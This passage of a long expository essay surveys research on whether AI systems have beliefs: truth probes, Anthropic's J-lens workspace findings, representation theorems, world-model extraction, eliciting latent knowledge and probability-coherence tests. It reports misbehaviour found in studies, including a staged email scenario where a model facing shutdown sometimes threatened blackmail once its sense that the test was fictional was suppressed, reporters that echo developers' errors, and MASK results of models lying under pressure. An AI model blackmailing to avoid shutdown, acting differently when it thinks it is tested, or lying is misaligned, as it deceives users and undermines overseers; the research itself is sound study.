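Wording mattered too. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. But adding a question also helped a probe trained on two-step arithmetic, which did poorly on city facts without one and scored 0.96 with one. Their models had at most 9 billion weights, and they didn't check whether the models could answer the harder items, so some of the failures may have occurred because the model had no correct belief to find.

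*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. It also covered several kinds of lying, such as telling users what they want to hear. Probes trained on one domain often did poorly on another, but a probe trained on all the domains together did well. The paper concludes that models have general truth directions as well as directions that work in only one or a few domains. A researcher can therefore find a fairly uniform representation of truth, but a probe trained on one subject may not have found it.

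### Why decoding can't show use

The fourth standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation as a belief when it works out what to output. Decoding can't establish this, however accurate it is. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the problem with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew predicts the opposite of whatever he says and is always right. The nephew's forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them or invest according to them.

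Training rewards a probe for matching its labels. If a model represented a common misconception as true, a flexible enough probe could learn to reverse the signal for that topic. It would then report the truth when the researchers wanted to know what the model believed.

Editing a model's activations can help test whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true or false and recorded the probabilities it gave to the words "True" and "False". Then they shifted the activations along their truth direction, so that the probe would classify a true statement as false, and recorded the probabilities again. If such edits consistently make the model's answers worse, that is evidence that the model was using that information.

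This still tests only one task, in which the model is explicitly judging truth. Beliefs should also affect what a model does when nobody asks about them. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should stop recommending the umbrella. But the effect of such an edit should depend on the model's aims. True beliefs help an honest model to inform people and a dishonest one to deceive them, so the same edit could have opposite effects on what the two say. The effect of editing grammar is easier to predict. If researchers change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is".

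*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also reports that interventions were more effective along domain-specific directions than along general ones. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single representation to meet all four standards, because the general directions are more uniform but have less influence on what the model does. Even passing every test would not show whether the model believes a claim or merely accepts it for the sake of a task.

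### Facts that a model encodes but doesn't state

If internal readings can be more accurate than a model's answers, the model may contain knowledge that it doesn't express. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how much. They gave three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions. The questions were about who someone married, who wrote a book, who made a product or which record label an artist belonged to, and each had a single right answer. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it wasn't among them. Another language model marked the answers as right or wrong.

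They then scored every answer and paired each correct one with each incorrect one. They defined the model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. For external knowledge, they used three scores that depend only on output probabilities: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. For internal knowledge, they scored answers with a linear probe on the model's activations after it had read the question and the answer. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

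One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are three of the scores for the model Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
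| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model answers "BMW" about three-quarters of the time, yet the probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones. Across the three models, the internal knowledge score was on average 40% higher than the best external score (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, largely because Llama was good at recognising correct answers when asked about them directly.

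In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This limits how much the hidden knowledge can help in practice. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer.

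Gekhman and colleagues show that the activations contain information about which answer is right, but it is less clear that the models believe those answers. In the Volvo example, the probe gives "Volvo Buses" less than an even chance of being correct and "Volvo" only 8%, so it ranks the answers well but rates none of them as more likely right than wrong. The probe also had an advantage over the external scores because it was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds. Gekhman and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so they didn't test whether the models use this information. On a dispositional account of belief, a model that usually answers "BMW" can hardly count as believing that Volvo makes the B58, regardless of what a probe can extract from it.

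### Finding the words a model is ready to say

Truth probes require researchers to choose the sentences in advance. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, can reveal what a model is processing without that choice. Anthropic published the method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). It links each word (strictly, each token) in the model's vocabulary to a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later.

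To find the patterns, they calculate how a tiny change to the activations in one layer would change the activations in the final layer, at the same position in the text and at every later one. They average the results over 1,000 texts to get one table of numbers, *J*, for each layer. Multiplying a layer's activations by *J* gives an estimate of their typical effect on the final layer, and the model's usual last step turns that estimate into a score for every word.

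The averaging matters because a pattern can make a word more likely for reasons specific to one text. In a text about spiders' legs, the pattern for "spider" may also make "eight" more likely, but in most texts it won't. The average therefore mainly keeps the link between the pattern and the word "spider".

The J-lens can reveal steps that a model never writes down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the J-lens before the model answers "8". Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", and the answer changed to "6". Swaps like this produced the predicted answer for 70% of 50 similar prompts. In another test, replacing the "France" pattern with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China.

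Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of these patterns the J-space. Only about 25 of its patterns are active at any moment, and it accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. To test whether the J-space matters more than the rest, they worked out the representation of each intermediate concept without using the J-lens, then split it into the parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted for 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger outside part changed it as predicted for 28%, and for only 6% when they stopped the change from spreading back into the J-space. This is much better evidence of use than decoding provides, at least for the unspoken steps in short chains of reasoning.

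They also removed the ten most active patterns at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. In the heaviest version, accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell to nearly zero, and performance on translation, summarising and sonnet writing fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. But the model could still classify the sentiment of a text, find answers in a passage and do multiple-choice tests about as well as before. Its performance on mathematical problems fell less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text held the intermediate steps instead.

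A model can use information that isn't in its J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the patterns for "Spanish" and "French". Claude then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and chose Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It is hard to say which language the model believed the passage was in, because its answers suggest French and its continuation suggests Spanish.

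### Limits of the comparison with human thought

Gurnee and colleagues borrowed the idea of a workspace from neuroscience. In global workspace theory, most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and information becomes conscious when a shared system broadcasts it to many specialised processes. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, welcome the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They regard the J-space as a landmark finding but also list several differences.

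In people, information enters the workspace abruptly and competes with whatever is already there. Dehaene and Naccache thought that the first draft of the research hadn't established this for Claude, but later experiments with ambiguous words found a sharp switch to one interpretation in the middle layers. The J-space also seemed too large, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory. Further analysis suggested that its 25 or so patterns amount to about six coherent ideas, because many of the active words are closely related. The J-space still differs from the human workspace in that it has no dedicated neurons, shares its activations with other information through superposition, and has nothing to keep it active when there is no text to process.

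Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. The lack of memory matters for belief as well as for consciousness. People still believe that Paris is in France while they think about lunch, but the J-lens shows only what is active at a particular point in a text. Any lasting belief Claude has about Paris must be in its weights, and it need not appear in the J-lens when the text is about something else.

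### Why an active concept isn't a belief

The content of a belief is a proposition, which a single word usually doesn't express. If the J-lens shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", the model may be representing that spiders have eight legs, but the same words would appear if the model were representing that something with eight legs isn't a spider. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-lens treats the workspace as a loose collection of concepts and doesn't show how they are related.

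Some of their experiments activate a concept without giving the model anything to believe about it. They asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in the J-lens. They also told models to ignore a concept, which made the concept more active than if they hadn't mentioned it.

The distinction matters for safety tests. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens before the model had written anything, and it never threatened blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these patterns and related ones, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

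The intervention shows that the patterns affected the model's behaviour. The simplest explanation is that the model believed the scenario was staged. But "fictional" could also have been active because the model was considering whether the scenario was fictional, or because it was treating the emails as a story without having reached a view. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could keep the emails the same, add good evidence that they are real, and see whether the patterns fade and the behaviour changes.

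A truth probe can assess a complete sentence, such as "This scenario is staged", but only if a researcher thinks of the sentence first. Natural language autoencoders describe activations in whole sentences, so they can express relations between concepts that the J-lens misses, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that these descriptions are more likely to contain made-up content.

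## What behaviour can prove about beliefs

Researchers who can't see a system's activations can still ask what its choices imply about its beliefs. Several theorems give exact answers for systems that choose consistently or well. Most rely on finding the point where the system switches from one option to another.

### Credences from choices

Suppose someone must choose between winning $100 if it rains tomorrow and winning $100 if they draw a red ball from a bag of 100 balls. With 10 red balls in the bag they pick the rain, and with 90 they pick the bag. If they switch at 30 as red balls are added, their credence in rain is about 0.3. It doesn't matter how much they want the money, because the prize is the same either way.

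In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described how to work out both credences and utilities (numbers that measure how much someone values each outcome) from choices like these. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which lists seven axioms for preferences. Under one axiom, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Under another, if two options have the same result when it rains, the choice between them shouldn't depend on what that result is. Savage proved that if a person's preferences obey all seven axioms, exactly one set of credences and essentially one set of utilities fit them, meaning that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the credences.

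Philosophers call this a representation theorem because it shows that credences and utilities can represent the preferences. It does not show how a person makes their choices. One person might calculate expected utilities and another might look up each answer in a table, but if they make the same choices, the theorem assigns them the same credences.

The credences don't have to be accurate either. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that one may be able to assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that picks every action at random. Such an agent may have learned nothing about the world.

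Savage also had to assume that a prize is worth the same whatever the weather. Suppose Ann's credence in rain is 0.5, but $100 is worth twice as much to her on a wet day, when she needs a taxi. A ticket that pays if it rains is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 to her, and one that pays if it stays dry is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Bob values money the same in any weather and has a credence of 2/3 in rain, so the tickets are worth 2/3 and 1/3 to him. Both value the rain ticket twice as much as the dry one, so they will make the same choices between all such tickets. Savage's method gives both a credence of 2/3, which is wrong for Ann. Different ratings of how bad a crash would be hid the different credences of programs A and B in the same way.

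The theorem is also hard to apply to AI systems. It requires a preference between every pair of options, but an observer usually sees only the option the system picks. According to Richens and colleagues, most current systems also don't satisfy the axioms.

### Agents that cope with change

Other theorems assume that an agent is competent, which is easier to measure than whether it obeys axioms. An early attempt was Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's "good regulator theorem" (1970). Richens and Everitt (2024) note in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that it establishes only that some optimal controller gives a fixed response to each state of the system. A controller that always does the same thing meets that description, so the theorem does not support the claim people often cite it for, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

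Richens and Everitt proved a stronger result, that agents need a causal model to cope with changes to their environment. A causal model describes what would happen if someone changed one of the variables. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a particular treatment. She knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

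A simplified case shows how to recover such a model from decisions alone. Suppose a doctor must decide which patients to treat for an infection she can't test for. Treating a healthy patient is as bad as failing to treat an infected one. Researchers want to know whether she thinks a vaccine prevents the infection.

They first show her a ward where nobody has had the vaccine because none was delivered. She treats everyone, so her credence that any given patient is infected must be above 0.5. The researchers then replace some of the patients with people who are certainly healthy and tell her the share replaced. She stops treating when the share reaches 37.5%. At that point she must put the overall chance of infection at 0.5, so if *p* is her credence for the original patients, 0.625*p* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.8.

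In a second ward, the researchers have vaccinated everyone, and the doctor treats nobody. This time they add people who are certainly infected, and she starts treating when these people make up one sixth of the ward. Now 1/6 + (5/6)*p* = 0.5, so *p* = 0.4. The missed delivery and the researchers determined who got the vaccine, so the difference between 0.8 and 0.4 can't come from cautious people choosing vaccination more often. The doctor is acting as if the vaccine prevents infection. If her decisions are the best possible in every ward, 0.8 and 0.4 are also the true probabilities.

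Richens and Everitt proved that comparisons like these can recover the full causal model of everything that affects how good the decisions are, including variables the agent never observes. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missed.

The theorem requires the agent to do well under a very large set of changes, including ones that fix any variable at any value, and the researchers to know its utilities. It also requires that the agent's decision not affect the variables that determine whether the decision was right. The theorem therefore covers diagnosis but not steering a car, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. It does not hold when the probabilities happen to cancel out exactly, but this is vanishingly rare.

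### Extracting a model with either-or goals

Richens and colleagues later proved a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals in an environment that stays the same. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from its goal and what has happened so far. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.5, the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best agent would.

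Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time, and we want to infer this number from the robot's choices. We give the robot a goal that involves flashing a green or red light, then pushing the door ten times and closing it after each success. It achieves the goal if it flashed green and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it flashed red and the door opens more than *k* times. The robot can't influence how many pushes work, so its choice of light is a bet on whether more than *k* will.

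| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Best light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | green |

We repeat the question for every *k* from 0 to 10. A perfect robot switches from red to green at 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10 = 0.7. It would also switch at 7 for any true probability between about 0.645 and 0.742, so ten pushes can't give a more precise answer. A robot with δ = 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8, because choosing the worse light at 6 or 7 still gives it more than half the best chance of success.

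More pushes give a better estimate. If *p* is the true probability and *N* is the number of pushes, the error is at most

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / (*N*(1 − δ)) ).

With *p* = 0.7 and δ = 0.5, this is 0.20 for ten pushes and 0.02 for a thousand. Even for a robot that succeeds only 1% as often as the best one, it is less than 0.05 with 10,000 pushes. For near-perfect agents, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√*N* + 1/*N*.

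Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces a table of how the environment responds to the agent, which anyone can use to simulate the environment. Richens and colleagues call such a table a world model.

The table may leave out rare events. Suppose each push has a one in a thousand chance of breaking the door's hinges. The hinges then have a 61% chance of surviving 500 pushes, so even a perfect robot will bet that they will survive, as it would if they were unbreakable. Only longer goals could reveal that the robot knows about the risk.

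Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents they trained failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. The extracted probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and got closer as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The procedure doesn't work for short-sighted agents, which care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Suppose pushing opens a door 70% of the time and pulling opens it 20% of the time. A short-sighted agent that wants the door open will push, but it would also push if the figures were 30% and 20%, or 100% and 0%. It has to know which action works better, but not how well each works. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can narrow down any single probability from such an agent's choices, even if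 the agent always chooses perfectly.

Their theorem also assumes that the agent sees its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it.

### An internal model or only a policy that implies one

The extraction procedure would also work on a table like program C. If someone wrote down the best light for every *k*, the table would switch at 7 and we would again extract 0.7. The theorem therefore shows that a capable agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that some part of the agent represents the probability or that the agent consults such a part when it chooses. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this and say they can't draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows.

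There is still some reason to expect more than a table. The test environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions, so extracting all of them with goals of 50 tries each takes about 100,000 questions. The agent could receive far more goals than that, since a goal can combine any of these transitions in any order. A network that handles them all probably doesn't store a separate answer for each, and computing the answers from a shared set of probabilities would take much less space. But the proof needs only the small set of goals used in the extraction, and a table could cover those.

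The procedure does avoid one problem with white-box methods. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps could find an algorithm in a network with random weights, because the map itself computed the algorithm. Richens and colleagues use the same procedure for every agent and fit nothing to its internals, so an accurate result can't come from a map that has learned the answer. The result also supports the search for world models inside networks. A network computes its choices from its activations, so any information we can recover from its choices must be in the activations too, although a simple probe might not find it.

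The extracted number is a fact about the door, and the agent's opinion may differ from it. Suppose a robot thinks the door opens 90% of the time when it really opens 70% of the time. The robot switches at 9, so the procedure returns the robot's own estimate of 0.9. But when *k* is 8, the robot bets on more than eight openings, which has a 15% chance of success, while the other bet has an 85% chance. That choice is too poor for a robot with δ = 0.5. With 100 pushes, the same mistake leads it to bet on at least 90 openings, which has a chance of less than one in 100,000. Agents that succeed at long goals therefore can't be very wrong about the probabilities those goals depend on.

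Richens and colleagues replace the assumption that the agent succeeds with the assumption that its choices are nearly the best ones according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, with the same limit on the recovery error, even when the model itself is wrong. But this version can't prove that the agent has a model, because it assumes one from the start.

### Two models that fit the same patients

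An observer often sees an AI system in only one environment and wants to predict what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much the observer can predict if the system acts on a world model the observer can't see. They assume that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was trained, and that the observer knows what the system is trying to achieve.

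Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, numbered 0 and 1. Each patient's blood pressure is 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 if good and 0 if bad. Patients come in five equally common types, but nobody can tell which type a patient is. The AI will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows the outcomes in training and what two possible internal models predict for the new patients.

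| Type | Blood pressure in training | Training: treatment 0 | Training: treatment 1 | Model 1: treatment 0 | Model 1: treatment 1 | Model 2: treatment 0 | Model 2: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

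Both models predict the training outcomes perfectly, so an AI with either model prefers treatment 1 in training. When blood pressure is fixed at 1, an AI with model 1 expects treatment 1 to succeed 80% of the time and treatment 0 to succeed 20% of the time, so it continues to choose treatment 1. An AI with model 2 expects treatment 1 to succeed 40% of the time and treatment 0 to succeed 80% of the time, so it switches to treatment 0. The observer cannot determine from the training data which treatment the AI will choose.

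The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. They disagree only about the other three types, whose blood pressure was never 1 in training, so no training outcome could contradict either model.

The observer can still rule out some beliefs. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was 1 in training, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. These patients give treatment 1 an advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 in the overall success rate. The other 60% could shift this advantage by up to 0.6 in either direction, so the AI must believe that the overall advantage is between −0.4 and 0.8. Without any data, the advantage could have been anywhere between −1 and 1. Because the narrower range still includes negative values, the observer can't rule out that the AI will choose treatment 0.

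Bellot and colleagues' main theorem generalises this calculation. An observer can rule out a decision if some alternative would still be better even if, in every case the data don't cover, the alternative did as badly as possible and the decision did as well as possible. If no alternative passes this test, some possible internal model fits all the data and makes the decision the best choice. In the medical example, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of the training patients had a blood pressure of 1 and the treatments worked as well on them as before. Those patients would then give the alternative an overall advantage of more than one third, which the remaining patients, fewer than a third of the total, couldn't cancel out.

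Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's predictions about training may be off by up to 0.1 in total, the advantage could be anywhere from −0.55 to 0.88. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, its behaviour in training rules out nothing. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the range, so the result doesn't conflict with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which requires the agent's decisions under a huge number of changes. Seeing the AI treat a single group of patients who take the second drug would let the observer reject one of the two models, but only after those patients had been treated.

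Some beliefs remain hidden even with perfect data from training. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes its own decisions are fair, meaning that people would have done equally well in a different group. Suppose 70% of people in one group have a good outcome after a certain decision. The AI might believe that in the other group all of them would have had bad outcomes, or that all would have had good ones. The change it expects in the rate of good outcomes could therefore be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. In general, the range always has a width of 1 and includes 0. For systems like Herrmann and Levinstein's job interviewer, an observer can therefore never show from such data that the AI considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them even roughly fair.

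### Training a system to report its beliefs

We could find out what an AI system believes much more easily if it answered honestly when asked. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the problem of training a system to do this "eliciting latent knowledge". Facts are latent for someone who can't observe them directly, and the problem is hardest when the AI knows things that its developers can't check. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues defined the problem mathematically and proved that a large class of training methods can't be guaranteed to solve it.

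Their main example is an AI weather reporter. It receives the temperature, rainfall and wind speed from a weather station and answers questions about the weather. If the developers ask about the temperature, they can compare the answer with the measurement. But the station doesn't measure sunshine, so if they ask whether the sun was shining, they can only reward the answer that matches their own best guess.

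Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own model. An honest answer can be false, just as a football referee may honestly repeat a linesman's mistake. A system can also give a true answer that it doesn't believe. Honesty and truth coincide if the system is capable enough and its observations are enough to determine the answer.

Suppose the training reports all come from a cool country. The developers assume that warm, dry days are sunny, and this is true of every day in the training data. A reporter that gives its own best guess gets full marks, as does one that predicts what the developers will think, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. Then the developers start using the system in a hotter country, where most warm, dry days are overcast. The AI knows this, but the developers don't. Asked about a warm, dry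 day there, the honest reporter answers that the sun wasn't shining, while the simulator answers that it was, although it believes the opposite.

The two systems in the medical example had the same goal but different beliefs, whereas these two reporters can have the same beliefs about the weather and differ only in their goals. The two systems in each example behave identically in training.

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. If the training method doesn't favour some of the systems that perform perfectly in training over others, it may produce an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, no honest system can perform perfectly, because perfect performance requires repeating those mistakes. Random mistakes, such as occasionally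 clicking the wrong button, needn't have this effect because the system can't predict them.

Scoring rules can reward human forecasters for reporting their real credences, but nobody can calculate the score until the outcome is known. These rules don't solve the problem for developers, who want honest answers to questions that nobody will ever be able to check.

The theorem relies on several simplifying assumptions. The developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables, and every question asks for the value of one of them. This excludes an AI that thinks in concepts its developers lack. The AI is never wrong about what it observes and makes the best possible use of its model. The evaluator also has a correct model of the world and makes mistakes only because of missing information. Most of these assumptions make honesty easier to achieve, so dropping them is unlikely to help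 the developers.

The assumption of indifference is more open to question. Friedl and colleagues define a method as indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. If we assume this for every system that performs perfectly in training, we only have to show that the simulator is one of them, which is fairly easy. But real training methods may favour some systems over others, for example because one is simpler for a network to learn. If honest reporting is simpler than modelling the developers, training might usually produce honest reporters. It might also favour simulators, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely either result is.

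The theorem also allows training on a wider range of cases. If the developers find out whether the sun was shining in the hotter country, they can add those days to the training data and penalise this simulator. They would need to do the same wherever else their judgement fails, including where they don't realise it does. They could also use white-box evidence, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods could provide feedback in training. This could get around the theorem if the evidence distinguishes what the reporter believes about the sunshine from what it expects the developers to believe, since a simulator may represent both.

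## Testing a language model's beliefs from the outside

The simplest way to find out whether a language model believes that the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths is to ask it. A "no" is only weak evidence, because the model might answer differently if someone reworded the question, or might say "no" to any question about mammoths. Stronger tests add more questions and choices, and check whether the model's responses are consistent, as they should be if they come from a belief. Even these tests provide evidence but not proof, because the theorems about behaviour require observing a model pursue every goal or cope with every change, which nobody can do.

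Repeating the question helps rule out chance, because the software picks tokens partly at random. Rewording it helps rule out an answer that depends on a particular phrase. Asking about consequences, such as whether a visitor to the zoo could photograph a live mammoth, helps rule out an isolated memorised sentence. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) similarly treats right answers about neighbouring facts as evidence that a model's answer belongs to a structured set of beliefs.

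A model can give consistent answers without having a stable belief. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a game of twenty questions in which the model secretly chooses a target and the user tries to guess it. The model could start with a dog as the target, confirm that the target is a mammal and a pet, and finish with a cat. It would never have contradicted itself, because each answer only has to fit the ones already in the chat. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking each question in a separate chat, where the model can't see its other answers.

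### Whether stated probabilities fit together

If a model states its beliefs as probabilities, researchers can check them against the rules of probability without knowing the right answers. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about 14 possible events on the next day, each in a separate session. In one set of answers, the probability was 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise and 0.8167 for one or the other. The last number should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two.

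Someone could exploit this mistake with tickets that pay 1 if an event happens. They would buy a ticket for the fall and one for the rise from the model for a total of 0.7833, and sell it a ticket for "one or the other" for 0.8167. The payouts cancel out, so they keep about 0.033 whatever the stock does. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar divide the profit by the number of tickets, which gives 0.011 here. This is also how far each of the three answers would have to move to make them consistent.

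By this measure, the average error was 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and about 20 percentage points for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones were usually more accurate.

Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, and the worst of them increased its error about tenfold. Even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" had a significant effect. The model's answers were identical in all five runs 95% of the time, so randomness was not the main cause of the original errors. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in a single prompt, nearly all of the incoherence disappeared.

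Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about future events, such as whether a film would get a rating of at least 95%. They tested three rules: the probabilities of all the possible outcomes should add up to 1, a narrow event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. When they asked the questions in separate chats, the three models mostly broke each rule more than half the time. When they asked them in a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one.

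One explanation is that the model has a stable credence but reports it imprecisely when it sees only one question. Another is that it has no stable credence and makes the numbers it can see agree with each other. Filbry and colleagues favour something like the second explanation, since they attribute the inconsistency to the lack of a persistent representation shared between chats. For GPT-OSS-120B, though, the differences between sessions were so small that it is also plausible that the model has a stable credence and reports it with slight noise.

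Language models follow some rules of probability more reliably than others. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated "A and B" as more likely than A alone in its English questions. Mistral Large did so 10% of the time. On questions where the probability should steadily rise or fall as some factor increases, all five models tested got the direction wrong in 28–33% of cases. An early study, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), found that models' errors resembled people's. For example, repeated estimates varied most when the average estimate was near the middle of the scale.

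### Whether models update on evidence

Beliefs should also change by the right amount when new evidence comes in. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), using short texts in which someone mentions a preference and then names a favourite author. If the speaker prefers "social observers", Jane Austen should become more likely relative to William Shakespeare. The size of the change should depend on the probability the model assigns to that remark coming from a fan of each author. The researchers calculated the expected change from the model's own output probabilities and compared it with the actual change.

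Larger models came closer to Bayes' rule, but every model changed its probabilities too little. In Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion weights, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 typically multiplied them by about 3. These models were trained only to predict text, and the probabilities were for particular words, so it isn't clear that the test measured credences.

Filbry and colleagues tested newer models on invented worlds, each with eight kinds of protein and six experiments that help tell them apart. They gave the models all the relevant probabilities and asked them to update after each experiment. When the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, the probability they gave to the right protein by the end was on average more than 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal observer who chose its own experiments. With written reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched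 the ideal observer throughout.

This shows that a model can apply Bayes' rule when given the numbers and asked for the result. It is much weaker evidence that the model updates its ordinary beliefs the same way, just as a student who gets full marks in a statistics exam may still overreact to the news.

### The same question under pressure

The Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge (MASK) benchmark tests whether a model contradicts itself when given a reason to say something false. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built 1,500 test cases around claims with known answers. One claim is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

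In one method, researchers ask the model a neutral question three times to find out what it believes. For yes-or-no claims, they also ask two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the matter.

In a separate chat, the researchers give the model a task or role in which the false answer would be useful. For the poverty claim, the task could be writing a press release for a politician who boasts of having nearly ended poverty. Another language model then identifies which answer, if any, each reply gives. A reply under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answers, even if it is true, but not if it avoids the question. When the researchers checked 150 cases by hand, their verdicts agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

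None of the 30 models tested was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but also tended to lie more.

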